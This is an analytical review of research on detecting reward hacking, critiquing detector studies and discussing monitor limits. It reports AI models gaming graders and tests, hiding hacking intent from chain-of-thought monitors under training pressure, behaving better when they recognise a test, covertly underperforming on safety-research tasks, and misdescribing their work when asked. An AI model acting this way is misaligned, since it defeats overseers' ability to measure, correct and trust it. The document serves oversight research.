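|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | 2,156 episodes | 1,200 answers |
| Tasks | 15 environments: 5 Atari games, 4 simulated robots, 3 grid worlds, 3 custom-built | Summaries, instruction following, safety refusals, long answers with citations |
| Optimizers | 5 reinforcement learning algorithms | DPO and RLHF, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters |
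| Proxy score | The environment's reward | A score from GPT-4 or a Llama judge |
| True objective | Measures such as finishing the game or saving energy | Human preference |
| Share of exploits | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| Precision | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| Recall | 81.7% | 78.6% |

The precision on control tasks implies a false alarm rate of about 6%, so most alarms would be false if only 2% of episodes were exploits.

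Three experts labelled the episodes, and three annotators labelled the answers. Both groups agreed fairly well among themselves, but some labels are debatable. In one Breakout episode labelled as exploitation, the agent used the well-known strategy of tunnelling through the bricks. Akter and colleagues write that the agent kept gaining points without progress towards completing the level. That is hard to understand, because points in Breakout come only from breaking bricks. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) state in their paper's *Responsible NLP Checklist* that they did not publish the full instructions for annotating the answers, so other researchers can't check exactly what counted as gaming.

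### Measuring sensitivity to format

For language models, the stress test works as follows:

1. It rewrites an answer five times in a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. The length stays within 5% of the original.
2. It rewrites the answer five more times with the same format, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information.
3. Automatic checks compare the meaning of each rewrite with the original. In a sample of rewrites, people agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of cases.
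4. The judge scores every version. Δfmt is the average drop in score after a change of format, and Δcnt is the average drop after a change of content.
5. The test computes the share of the total sensitivity that is due to format,

G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer with G above 0.6 counts as an exploit.

Akter and colleagues give two examples, for which G follows from their numbers:

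| Answer | Judge's score | Human score | Δfmt | Δcnt | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear summary | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Repetitive text with many bullet points and headers | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |

The clear summary has a G of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.15), or 0.35, so the test correctly passes it. The repetitive answer's G of 1.63 is well above the threshold, but it is also outside the 0 to 1 range the paper gives for G. That range holds only if neither difference is negative. If paraphrasing had improved the repetitive answer's score by 0.40 instead of 0.12, G would be 0.31 / (−0.09), or about −3.4, and the test would have passed the answer.

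Another problem is that the content rewrites are meant to preserve meaning, so a good answer should keep its score after a paraphrase, leaving Δcnt close to zero. An honest answer that loses 0.02 points after reformatting and 0.01 after paraphrasing has a G of 0.67, so the test flags it even though its score barely changed in either case. Requiring a minimum Δfmt would prevent such false alarms.

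The average results for summaries are also hard to interpret. Adding bullet points and headers raised the judge's score by 0.23 on average, which Akter and colleagues take as a sign of exploitation. The increase shows that the judge favors this format, but an answer that gains from added bullet points was not yet fully exploiting that weakness.

Despite these problems, the reported results are stable across different kinds of text. The full detector combines the stress test with a correlation tracker and a check for invalid reasoning. Its F1 score fell only from 0.734 to 0.709 on three new kinds of rewriting, including reordered sentences and a more casual tone. It also worked on Mistral and Qwen models with the thresholds chosen for Llama. Removing the stress test lowered F1 from 0.734 to 0.694, so the other two parts achieve most of the performance without it.

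### Does the detection bound hold?

Akter and colleagues also offer a theorem that connects G to the gap between the judge's score J and the true quality H. If G exceeds a threshold τ, the theorem gives

J(y) − H(y) ≥ τ/(1 − τ) · Δcnt − allowance for errors in the automatic checks

The proof compares an answer y with a reformatted version y′. If reformatting changes true quality by at most δ, then

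J(y) − H(y) ≥ [J(y) − J(y′)] + [J(y′) − H(y′)] − δ

This step is correct. The proof then keeps the first bracket, the sensitivity to format, and drops the second. Dropping it is valid only if the second bracket is never negative, meaning the judge never underrates the reformatted answer. The theorem's assumptions don't guarantee this.

The theorem has a simple counterexample. Suppose the true quality is 0.8 in both formats, and the judge gives 0.7 to the original answer and 0.4 to the reformatted version. If Δcnt is 0.1, G is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With τ at 0.6 and no errors in the checks, the theorem implies that the judge overrates the original answer by at least 0.15, but the judge underrates it by 0.1.

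The argument does prove a weaker result:

[J(y) − H(y)] − [J(y′) − H(y′)] ≥ [J(y) − J(y′)] − δ

The judge favors the original over the reformatted version by at least the difference in score minus δ. This supports using the test to find a judge's format preferences, but it doesn't establish that a flagged answer is worse than its score suggests.

Even a valid bound would provide little information about the repetitive answer in the table. Its Δcnt is −0.12, so the right-hand side is 1.5 × (−0.12) = −0.18 before any allowance for errors. The bound would then guarantee only that the judge doesn't underrate the answer by more than 0.18.

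### What carried over

Akter and colleagues count a component as transferring if it keeps at least 90% of its performance in the other domain without modification. Their table of results is short:

| Component | Control tasks | Language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation tracking | Proxy reward and true reward | Judge's scores and human scores | Transfers directly |
| Design of the perturbations | Physics and game states | Format and content | Needs adaptation |
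| Timing of exploitation | Episodes 200–800 | Checkpoints 3–7 | Similar |
| Checks on the perturbations | Physical limits | Similarity of meaning | Needs adaptation |
| Combining detectors | 6 detectors | 3 detectors | Transfers directly |

Correlation tracking, which checks for a weakening relation between the proxy score and the true objective, reached an AUROC of 0.821 on control tasks and 0.798 on language models. The signal therefore had the same direction in both domains, which is the minimum requirement for transfer.

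The alarm threshold for control tasks did not transfer to language models. On control tasks, the alarm is triggered when the correlation, measured over windows of 50 time steps, falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. For language models, it is triggered when the fall exceeds the average fall during calibration by two standard deviations. Drops of 0.15 with the GPT-4 judge and 0.12 with the Llama judge were enough to trigger it. Over all of training, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama. Neither fall is close to 0.5, so the rule for control tasks would never have triggered an alarm. The similar AUROCs do not reflect this difference because AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

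Correlation tracking also fails the blindness test, since it needs the true reward or human scores. Polynomaly at least replaced the true reward with one vetted policy. Akter and colleagues describe their alarms as an early warning. The alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people preferred the trained model's answers less than half the time. But the correlation depends on human preferences, which they collected at all ten checkpoints. A developer who already collects that many human judgments could monitor quality directly, although the correlation may reveal a problem sooner.

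Under the published protocol, monitoring needs human labels only for calibration and occasional checks, which is inconsistent with tracking agreement with people at each checkpoint. The protocol also allows no alarms during checkpoints 1–5, which are reserved for calibration, but the two reported alarms came at checkpoints 3 and 4.

The similarity in timing is weak evidence. The window for control tasks covers 60% of a 1,000-episode training run, and the window for language models covers half of the ten checkpoints. Exploitation that began at a random moment would fall inside each window at least half the time. Timing is also less regular in other results on text. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, one Llama model's proxy and true scores separated only after long training when the exploit was sycophancy, but early and abruptly when it was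 gaming code tests. In the code case, true performance fell below its starting level.

"Combining detectors" transfers only in the sense that voting helped in both domains. The two ensembles have just the correlation tracker in common.

The table's conclusion about perturbations is based on even less evidence. The paper explains how one could vary an environment's physics or boundaries, much as the robotics tests varied friction and delay, but reports no results from doing so. None of the six detectors for control tasks uses perturbations.

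### The shape of the rewards

The six detectors measure the second candidate trace, an abnormal distribution of rewards, across many environments, which is rarely done. Each detector targets a different category of exploitation.

| Target | What the detector measures | Uses the true reward | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Ratio of proxy reward to true reward | yes | 0.847 |
| Wireheading (altering one's own reward processing) | Access to the reward code and mismatched reward signals | no | 0.834 |
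| Proxy optimization | Drop in the correlation of proxy and true reward | yes | 0.821 |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of three actions | no | 0.798 |
| Exploitation of bugs | Scores far outside the usual range | no | 0.785 |
| Reward tampering | Shape of the rewards within an episode | no | 0.763 |

The last detector describes each episode with ten numbers, including the mean and variance of the rewards, their skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), their kurtosis (how heavy its tails are), the trend over time and the number of sudden jumps. An Isolation Forest then flags episodes with unusual combinations of these numbers. It splits the data at random points and treats an episode as abnormal if only a few splits separate it from the others.

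Such statistics work poorly partly because honest rewards can also have an extreme distribution. Suppose an exploiting agent earns 1 point in each of 99 steps and 100 points from a bug in one step. An honest agent in another game earns nothing for 99 steps and 1 point for reaching the goal. Both sets of rewards have a skewness of about 9.8 and the same kurtosis, because neither measure changes when all rewards are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a fixed amount. The mean and variance differ, but they depend on how each game awards points.

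An AUROC of 0.763 is the lowest of the six, but the ranking is uncertain. The three most common categories make up 89.7% of the roughly 459 exploiting episodes, leaving only about 47 for reward tampering, bugs and wireheading together. Even if all 47 were reward tampering, a standard formula for sampling error would give a 95% interval of about ±0.08. The paper reports ±0.027, based on the variation between five splits of the data. The AUROCs also come from different categories, so the lowest may partly reflect a harder kind of exploit.

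The same study also tried to detect every kind of exploitation from the same ten numbers, using as a baseline a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal episodes. It reached an AUROC of 0.671. Reward shape therefore carries some information about exploitation in general, but much less than the comparison with the true reward does.

Reward statistics were also unhelpful in an image-generation study. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) trained a model against four reward models at once. In a test with one prompt, human experts saw exploitation of the reward model HPS begin at step 200, with defects such as excessive colour saturation and vertical stripes. Between steps 100 and 200, the mean HPS reward fell by only about 1%, while the mean reward from CLIP, another of the four models, fell by 7%. There was no clear anomaly in the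 standard deviations either. KL divergence rose sharply, but for all four rewards, so it could not be used to identify the cause. By step 300 it had fallen again, although the defects remained.

That case only loosely fits the definition of exploitation because the HPS reward did not rise during those steps, but it shows that visible damage can begin without a marked change in the average reward or its spread. The statistics also varied between prompts, so a limit based on one prompt could be wrong for another.

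### Exploits that do not depend on format

Akter and colleagues tested the limits of the stress test with 150 examples each of three kinds of exploit that survive a change of format. The table gives the share of these exploits each method caught.

| Exploit | Stress test | Correlation tracker | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format-dependent | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
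| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test alone caught only 11–18% of the exploits that do not depend on format, because an invented citation, for example, is just as false in a paragraph as in a bullet point. The full detector flags about 6% of honest answers, so a catch rate of 11.7% may be only slightly better than random flagging.

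The correlation tracker filled most of this gap, but it needs human scores. A developer without them has only the method that misses most of these exploits. The tracker also measures correlation across a group of answers, so an alarm alone does not identify which answer contains the invented citation.

### Moving detectors between environments

In the study's clearest test of transfer, which covered only control tasks, Akter and colleagues trained detectors on one type of environment and applied them to another without retuning. The table gives the F1 scores.

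| Trained on | Tested on Atari | Tested on simulated robots | Tested on grid worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Simulated robots | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Grid worlds | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The detectors scored 10 to 18 points lower on a new type of environment. They still did better than flagging every episode, which would give an F1 of about 0.45 on Atari and about 0.28 on simulated robot tasks.

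The detectors for specification gaming and proxy optimization transferred best, losing 8–12% of their performance. Both compare the proxy with the true reward, so an observer without the true reward cannot use them. The detector for bugs lost 22%. It relies partly on the quartile rule for extreme outliers, and the usual range of scores in one game is a poor guide to the range in another.

In a sample of 50 false alarms on control tasks, 42% involved new but legitimate strategies. For example, a simulated cheetah tried running backwards early in training. Its unusual actions triggered an alarm, but running backwards eventually led to a 12% improvement in energy efficiency.

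### The 2025 version and the reported figures

An earlier version of the study helps explain the missing perturbation results. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) covered only control tasks and included neither a stress test nor G. It reported the same precision (78.4%), recall (81.7%) and six AUROCs as the 2026 paper, but credited them to the ensemble of six detectors. The 2026 paper attributes the precision and recall to the Evaluator Stress Test. The detectors that produced these numbers did not use perturbations, so the numbers can't be evidence that perturbations work on control tasks.

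Several other figures are inconsistent. The 2025 version gives the ensemble's AUROC as 0.863 in a graph and 0.808 in a table. Both versions describe training one baseline on "2,156 expert-annotated non-hacking episodes", but 2,156 is the total number of annotated episodes, and more than a fifth of those were exploits.

For language models, the 2026 paper gives an overall F1 of 0.763 in some tables (precision 74.2%, recall 78.6%) and 0.734 in others (precision 71.7%, recall 75.2%). The higher set of figures is identical to the results for a single condition, summaries by the smaller Llama model trained with DPO and scored by GPT-4. The simple average F1 over all 32 combinations of task, model, training method and judge is about 0.744. These differences are small and don't change the general picture, but the headline figures are probably a little too high.

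The results for the 32 combinations also vary surprisingly little. If the 1,200 answers were spread evenly, each combination would have about 37, including six or seven exploits. Missing one more exploit would lower recall by about 15 percentage points, so the results should vary widely by chance. Yet all 32 recall figures lie between 72.5% and 80.1%. They may come from additional or pooled data, but they can't be 32 independent estimates from the annotated answers.

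No independent group appears to have replicated either version. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) cites the 2025 version as background on gaming by AI systems but does not test that version's detectors. The 2025 version states that its code and data are public, while the 2026 paper states that the code will be released upon acceptance.

### Other tests of a single detector

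Two other studies tested whether detectors fitted to one kind of exploitation work on another, though only within language models. The Auditor in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* transferred poorly to and from gamed code tests, but it passed a strict version of the separation test within a single domain. The researchers chose 500 genuine and 500 exploiting answers with similarly high rewards, averaging 0.91 and 0.89, so the reward alone could hardly distinguish them. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine and the exploiting ones 0.21.

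Quan and colleagues found that even a change in answer format can make a detector fail. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on either free-form or multiple-choice answers and tested it on both.

| Training | AUROC on free-form answers | AUROC on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Free-form answers | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple choice | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Each trained detector was almost perfect on its own form, but on the other form it did no better than guessing and worse than the untrained model. The kinds of exploitation also differ between the two collections (sycophancy, for example, appears only in the multiple-choice one), so form may not be the only cause of the failure to transfer. Training on several other sources also lowered the AUROC on School of Reward Hacks, from 0.869 to 0.729.

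How easy an exploit is to detect depends on what information the detector has. Without extra training, four of the stronger language models that Quan and colleagues tested classified 98–100% of the reward-tampering cases correctly, because a transcript can show a model overwriting the function that checks its answer. In the control tasks, where the detector received only the rewards, reward tampering had the lowest AUROC of any category.

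## Cases in which the expected traces were missing

A simple inequality sets an upper bound on how well any detector could perform with a given kind of record, such as a full transcript or the rewards alone.

### A limit on every detector

Let P(x) be the probability that an exploiting run produces the record x, and Q(x) the probability that an honest run does. The record can be a score, a transcript, a list of activations or all of them together. The total variation distance between exploiting and honest records is

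TV = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 when both kinds of run produce every record equally often, and 1 when no record could come from both. For any detector,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV

The proof takes three steps:

1. A detector flags some set of records, A. Its detection rate is the sum of P(x) over A and its false alarm rate is the sum of Q(x) over A, so the difference is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over A.
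2. This sum is largest when A contains exactly the records with P(x) > Q(x), because every other record adds zero or a negative amount.
3. P and Q both sum to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel. The positive ones therefore add up to half of Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is TV.

A detector that flags partly at random only averages over such sets, so it cannot do better.

In the invented example below, the record is what a model's written reasoning contains about a shortcut.

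| Written reasoning | Exploiting runs | Honest runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a shortcut | 50% | 2% | +48 |
| Hints at one | 20% | 18% | +2 |
| Contains neither | 30% | 80% | −50 |

The total variation (TV) distance is 0.5, so a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can catch at most 55% of exploiting runs. Its AUROC can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.875 here. If only 20% of exploiting runs contained a description of the shortcut and 60% contained neither sign, the distance would fall to 0.2. At the same false alarm rate, the detector could then catch at most 25% of exploiting runs, and if 2% of all runs were exploiting, at least nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

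Better analysis of the same record cannot overcome the limit, because a new statistic or a stronger language model reading the same text is another detector. The extreme case is a log of passes and fails, where successful exploits and honest solutions leave the same record, so the distance is zero.

A detector's failure does not show that the distance is small, since the detector may be bad, but its success gives a lower bound on the distance. The detector of Belenky and colleagues caught 83% of exploits at a 5% false alarm rate, so the distance in its test data was at least about 0.78.

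More runs can help if the distance is above zero, but not if it is zero. In the weaker version of the example, 20% of exploiting runs and 2% of honest runs describe a shortcut. Suppose each model either always exploits or never does. Raising an alarm when at least two of 20 independent runs from a model describe a shortcut would catch 93% of exploiting models, with a false alarm rate of 6%. This test classifies the model, not any single run.

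Collecting a new kind of data can help even when the existing records of exploiting and honest programs have the same distribution. If 90% of exploiting programs and 10% of honest ones fail a fresh set of hidden tests, the total variation distance between the two groups' records rises from zero to at least 0.8. The Chicago retest worked this way, as do impossible programming tasks. The inequality still holds, but it now applies to the record with the new result included.

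### When training penalizes the trace

P(x) is not fixed either, because training can change what exploiting runs look like. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also reached the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

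If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it openly mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Hacking-related terms fell by 61%, so tracking only the wording would have suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half. The terms fell much more than the number of openly mentioned hacks, so the model probably also used fewer of them in the hacks it did mention.

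The trace was weaker but still present, since the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks. In a comparable run without visible reasoning during training, the frequency of hack-related wording stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop, although the evidence is one small run compared with one other. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

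OpenAI had found a similar effect in deliberate experiments a year and a half earlier. In its 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, a language model checked a coding agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for reward hacking. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the agent's actions and outputs, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent. Adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents under light optimization, but under stronger optimization the agents learned to hide their intent.

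A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the same penalty can help early and do harm later. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.5 and an exploit earns 1. A detector catches every open exploit and subtracts 0.7 from its reward, but misses every silent one. The rewards are therefore 0.5 for honest work, 0.3 for an open exploit and 1 for a silent one. Training with a KL penalty can be idealized as multiplying each behaviour's starting share by e^(T · reward), where a larger T means stronger optimization, and rescaling the shares to add up to 100%.

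| Optimization (T) | Honest | Open exploits (alarms) | Silent exploits | All exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 28% | 9% | 37% |
| 8 | 44% | 9% | 48% | 56% |
| 12 | 11% | 1% | 88% | 89% |

The alarm rate keeps falling even after exploitation has stopped falling and started to rise, so it doesn't show the turning point. Exploits that the detector misses are very rare at first, so the penalty mostly moves the model from detectable exploits to honest work. Total exploitation rises only once the undetected exploits have become common enough. This result assumes that some exploits escape the detector and earn more reward than honest work. If the detector had caught every exploit, the penalty would have made the model honest.

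In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi generalizes this into a rule that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the method used to detect misbehavior. The rule would also forbid penalties on TRACE scores, energy loss or activations.

Filtering with a detector also applies some pressure, though much less. If 10% of trained models exploit their evaluator and a developer discards every model that triggers an alarm, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate reduces the share to about 2.3%. A second check with the same detector on the same records would find nothing in the models that remain. In the gradient-fingerprint experiments, filtering the training answers once improved accuracy, but the experiments did not test many rounds of filtering.

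### Models that recognize a test

A trace can also disappear because the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this effect in November 2026 by giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

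peralice calls the work very tentative, because it took only a couple of days. The comparison covers one environment, since such measurements are expensive, and peralice chose the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. The added line is also much more explicit than anything a model would normally see. It may have worked partly as a warning to behave well, like the general warning in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. The experiment therefore shows that Fable 5.2 responds to a statement about testing. It doesn't show how often the model concludes on its own that it is in a test.

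Other results in the same post suggest that low cheating rates on honeypots can be misleading. On a honeypot benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next-lowest model. But Fable 5.2 exploited the grader on an ordinary programming task where the grader was weak. peralice's overall impression is that the model exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

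A detector may perform differently in real use than in tests for the same reason. Suppose the 7% and 34% were a model's true exploit rates in testing and in use, and a detector caught 80% of the exploits in testing, or 5.6 of the 7 per 100 runs. In use, there would be 27 more exploits per 100 runs, of a kind the model avoids in tests, and the developer would have no data on how many of those the detector catches. If the original 7 still occurred, overall recall could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. A threshold chosen using the exploits that still occur in tests may work badly for the others.

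A model's awareness that it is being tested can enable exploitation as well as reduce it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Opus 4.6 recognized a web-search benchmark and used that knowledge to decrypt its answers. These answers would have looked like ordinary successes in a log of scores. A correction that always assumes tests understate exploitation would be wrong for such a benchmark.

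How much evaluation awareness matters for current models is mostly unknown. For Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each transcript of an automated behaviour audit, and a judge then rated the evidence from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the rating was 6 or higher, meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32–36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Trust in a test depends on what cheema calls evaluation invariance, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated, and a model could be invariant even if it recognized every test.

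More than one company has this problem. The news outlet Transformer reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned evaluation awareness much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, even though Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests of Astra much less informative.

### Searching for the wrong sign

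Sometimes the trace is missing because the failure is not the kind the observer expects. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on coding tasks framed as safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10% of graded items on those tasks, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. Because its score fell, this is not exploitation as defined here, and a search for inflated scores would have found nothing.

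Observers can also overestimate a countermeasure's effect if they look for only one form of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, so the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when only honest solutions were counted. The strictest instructions against cheating lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a fall of 74%, but the cheating also shifted from one form to another. If the most common form had gone from 90% of cases to 50%, a detector for that form alone would have shown a fall of 86%.

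Previous audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating, in 0.3% of logs in one audit and 3.4% of successful transcripts in another. Those audits covered other models and used different denominators, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, part of the difference may come from how closely the auditors looked, and a low count from a light audit is weak evidence that a benchmark is free of cheating.

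Asking the model is not a reliable substitute. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work misled peralice in a similar way. On a quick reading, several runs that the grader had marked as cheating looked like false alarms, because the model described a legitimate solution that did not match its code. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a wider trend in which leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

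### Relying on several signs

A common reply is that even if one sign disappears, several independent signs are unlikely to disappear together. The arithmetic supports this if they really are independent. Three detectors, each with 60% recall and a 2% false alarm rate, would together catch 94% of exploits and raise false alarms on 6% of honest runs if their errors were unrelated. If training reduced one of them to guessing, the three would still catch 84%. But if all three responded to the same feature of the exploit, they would catch only 60% to begin with, and losing that feature would disable all of them.

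Google's accident is the best evidence for the reply. The penalty weakened the sign of hacking in the written reasoning, while the sign in the solutions grew stronger. A real decline in hacking should have weakened both, so their disagreement was evidence that hacking had not declined. An observer could have noticed the disagreement without the true score, provided that the check on the solutions was not used in training. In the Fable 5.2 runs, comparing the model's account with its code likewise exposed the cheating.

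The Evaluator Stress Test gives weaker support. Adding other detectors to it greatly improved detection of exploits that do not depend on format, but most of the improvement came from human scores. The result is therefore stronger evidence for collecting new data than for combining signals that are easy to obtain.

Adding detectors is less effective against evaluation awareness. If a model works honestly whenever it recognizes a test, its scores, reasoning and code will all show no exploitation in that test, because none occurred. Internal measurements may be an exception. Anthropic's readouts linked test awareness to the model's choices, and PRIME scores stayed high even while exploitation was rare. Neither result measures how often the model would exploit an evaluator in real use.

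OpenAI already combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and automated agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring of internal use should be least affected by models recognising that they are being tested, because the work is real. The protection gained by combining methods depends on how often they miss the same exploit, which cannot be determined from each method's detection rate alone.
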